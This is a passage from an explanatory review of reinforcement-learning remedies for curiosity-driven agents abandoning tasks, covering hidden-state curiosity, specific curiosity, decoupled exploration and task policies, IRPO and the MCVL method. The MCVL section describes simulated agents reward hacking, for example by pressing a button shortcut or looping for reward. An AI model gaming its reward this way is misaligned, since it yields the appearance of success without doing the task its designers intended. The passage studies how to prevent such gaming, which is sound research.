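
The hidden state z is the model's internal summary of the situation. The distribution p(z) is the model's estimate of z before the agent sees the next observation, and q(z) is its estimate afterwards. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two differ. If the model already predicts that a wall's color will be random, seeing the color may not change the estimate, so the bonus can be zero.

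In tests of 360 agents of each type, the traps significantly reduced how often agents with prediction-error curiosity chose the better exit, but did not harm agents with hidden-state curiosity. Some agents that combined prediction-error curiosity with an entropy bonus only traveled in circles, apparently to keep watching the walls.

With the discount factor of 0.9, the break-even condition implies that circling would earn more than the left exit if the bonus exceeded roughly 0.1 per step, and more than the right exit if it exceeded roughly 0.5. Tinker and colleagues don't report the size of the bonus at the trap, so it is unknown whether circling earned more than either exit. They also don't show that the circling agents had ever learned to use the better exit. The agents were distracted, but it is unclear whether they had abandoned a goal.

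In a second experiment, the maze grew from one junction to two levels of junctions and then three, and the correct exit changed sides each time. Many agents without any bonus kept going to the old side, while agents with hidden-state curiosity quickly stopped using the wrong exits. Curiosity was therefore worth keeping if it could ignore the noise. But Tinker and colleagues found their settings by extensive trial and error, and say it can be difficult to balance the curiosity weight against the model's other settings.

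### Curiosity that ends with an answer

Most bonuses encourage the agent to return to whatever earned them. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) argue that human curiosity often ends once it is satisfied. A reader who wants to know how a novel ends, for example, doesn't buy the same book again after finishing it. The paper proposes that a machine's curiosity should likewise aim at a particular piece of information and stop once the machine has it.

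In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) placed an agent in an 11-by-11 grid, where visiting the central square made it curious about a randomly chosen square near the top. A temporary set of values led the agent straight to that square, and the software erased them on arrival. A permanent set stored the agent's lasting preferences. Over 30 trials of 5,000 steps, the squares that satisfied curiosity gained little permanent value.

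The central square gained the most, however, and the agent learned to return to it increasingly directly. Ady and colleagues intended this, because they also want machines to seek out situations that raise new questions, as the reader goes back to the bookshop for another novel. The maze robot could then lose interest in each corridor but never in the place that makes it curious about corridors. The prototype had no task reward, and the researchers specified by hand what would arouse and satisfy its curiosity, so we can't tell from it whether such an agent would finish a task.

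### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

Another approach is to train separate policies for exploration and for the task. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) train an exploration policy on both intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. They record its experience with only the extrinsic reward, then train a task policy on those records. After training, they use only the task policy.

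Separating the intrinsic reward keeps the bonus out of the task policy's objective, however large β is. If the exploring robot keeps circling but sometimes passes through the exit, the task policy can still learn to leave.

The drawback is that the task policy learns from another policy's behavior. One version corrects for this by weighting each action by the task policy's probability of taking it divided by the exploration policy's. If the task policy takes the exit 90% of the time and the exploration policy takes it 1% of the time, each recorded exit gets a weight of 90. A few rare events can then dominate an update. Schäfer and colleagues found that unstable weights tended to coincide with drops in the task policy's return. Penalizing differences between the two policies reduced the problem, but it also limits how far they can diverge.

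Hallway is a task designed so that exploring conflicts with staying at the goal. The agent walks right to a goal, earns +1 on arrival, and earns another +1 each time it stays there for ten steps. Each step spent moving right or staying gives a reward of −0.01. In some versions, the hallway continues past the goal.

With the goal ten steps away and a limit of 20 steps, walking there and staying would earn about 1.8, while walking there and then stepping back and forth would earn 0.85. Agents with a count bonus averaged 0.85 without separate policies and 0.84 with them, which suggests that both mostly stepped back and forth. Schäfer and colleagues saw this behavior in most of the agents without separate policies and some of those with them. They attribute it to the small penalty for staying, which made the second reward hard to discover, so these agents probably never learned the full task.

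Results on longer hallways were mixed. With ICM and a goal 30 steps away, separate policies raised the average return from 0.64 to 0.97 when the hallway continued past the goal, but lowered it from 1.16 to 0.52 when the hallway ended there. β still mattered with separate policies, since the exploration policy has to collect useful experience. In another task, two of the three decoupled algorithms did well for almost every value from 0.01 to 100, but in Hallway no method learned much at either extreme.

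Chen and colleagues tested their own adaptation of this method on Atari. On the games where RND helps, the adaptation's average score relative to PPO without a bonus was 1.54, compared with 385 for plain RND. A few games where PPO scores almost nothing probably dominate these averages, but the adaptation clearly lost most of the benefit of exploration.

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) connects the policies more closely. The software makes several copies of a base policy and trains each copy for five updates on a different intrinsic reward. It then measures how much task reward the copies earn and adjusts the base policy so that the next copies will earn more. The final policy still comes from training on an intrinsic reward, but the software selects it for its task return.

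This method had the best final performance in seven of nine maze and robot tasks, each run ten times, and one or two other methods matched it in the remaining two. It requires a lot of computation because, with six intrinsic rewards, each update of the base policy takes 30 exploratory updates. Simpler methods needed less experience in several tasks, though they often ended with a worse policy. Cho and Tran acknowledge that their update is biased and can miss the best policy, but performance got worse when they switched to the unbiased update partway through training.

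### Checking experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to stop a bad habit before it forms. Their method, MCVL, examines each new transition, which is a record of one state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. It works as follows:

1. The software makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one on the existing data and the other on the same data plus the new transition.
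2. It runs both resulting policies, in the real simulator or a learned model of it, and scores them with the agent's current estimates of reward and future return.
3. If the copy that learned from the transition scores lower, the software discards the transition and restarts the episode. Otherwise, the real agent may learn from it.

To save time, the software runs this check only when the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicts.

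MCVL needs initial data that contains no reward hacking. Without it, the agent can't use its estimates to distinguish the task from the shortcut. Opryshko and colleagues got this data either from a version of the environment without the shortcut or from random behavior that was unlikely to find it. In one grid world, all agents avoided the shortcut after 300 steps of training on such data. Without this training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary algorithm.

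Tests of MCVL covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. In one grid world, the agent had to move a box upward, but a button gave it +5 for moving the box down. Ordinary agents exploited the shortcuts, while MCVL agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. MCVL agents took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train on the robot tasks.

Much of the protection may come from the clean data rather than the check. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward model learned from clean data, agents still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check mattered where the frozen model contained errors.

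MCVL also guarantees that accepting a transition can't make the forecast policy worse by more than 2ε, provided the score of every relevant policy is within ε of its true return. But small errors in the reward model add up. With γ = 0.99 and test runs of 100 steps, an error of 0.01 per step allows ε to reach 0.63, even if the estimates of later reward are perfect. The guarantee then permits a loss of 1.27, which is more than the maze robot's whole exit reward. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real error to be smaller, because the same estimates score both copies and many errors cancel. The guarantee covers only one decision at a time, so small losses could accumulate.

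These experiments used flawed extrinsic rewards rather than curiosity bonuses. Opryshko and colleagues say that MCVL would not reject the CoastRunners boat's loop if the reward model had already learned to value the targets. A novelty bonus could cause the same problem if the clean data includes it, because the agent's estimates may then favor circling. To avoid this, designers would probably have to fit the estimates to the task reward alone.

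### Which remedy fits which cause?

None of these studies tested agents like Metoyer's, which failed because of an easy reset even though the best policy still included the task. Separate policies might not have helped those agents, because an exploring agent that rarely opens the door gives the task policy little to learn from. For comparison, the table includes the corrections that have a proof.

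| Remedy | Cause of abandonment it addresses | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| EIPO | The bonus outweighs a task the agent can already do | The task policy used as the standard has not learned the task |
| Fading β to zero | The bonus stays too large late in training | The bonus fades before the agent finds the goal |
| Learning progress or hidden-state curiosity | Noise keeps supplying a bonus | The agent still has a lot to learn away from the goal |
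| Curiosity that ceases | The same discovery keeps earning reward | The agent keeps looking for new questions |
| Separate policies | The bonus is part of the reward for the policy that does the task | The exploration policy collects too little useful experience |
| MCVL | The agent learns from a shortcut that its current estimates score as worse | The starting data is not clean, or the estimates already favor the shortcut |
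| Corrections with a proof | The bonus changes which policy is best | Training does not find the best policy |
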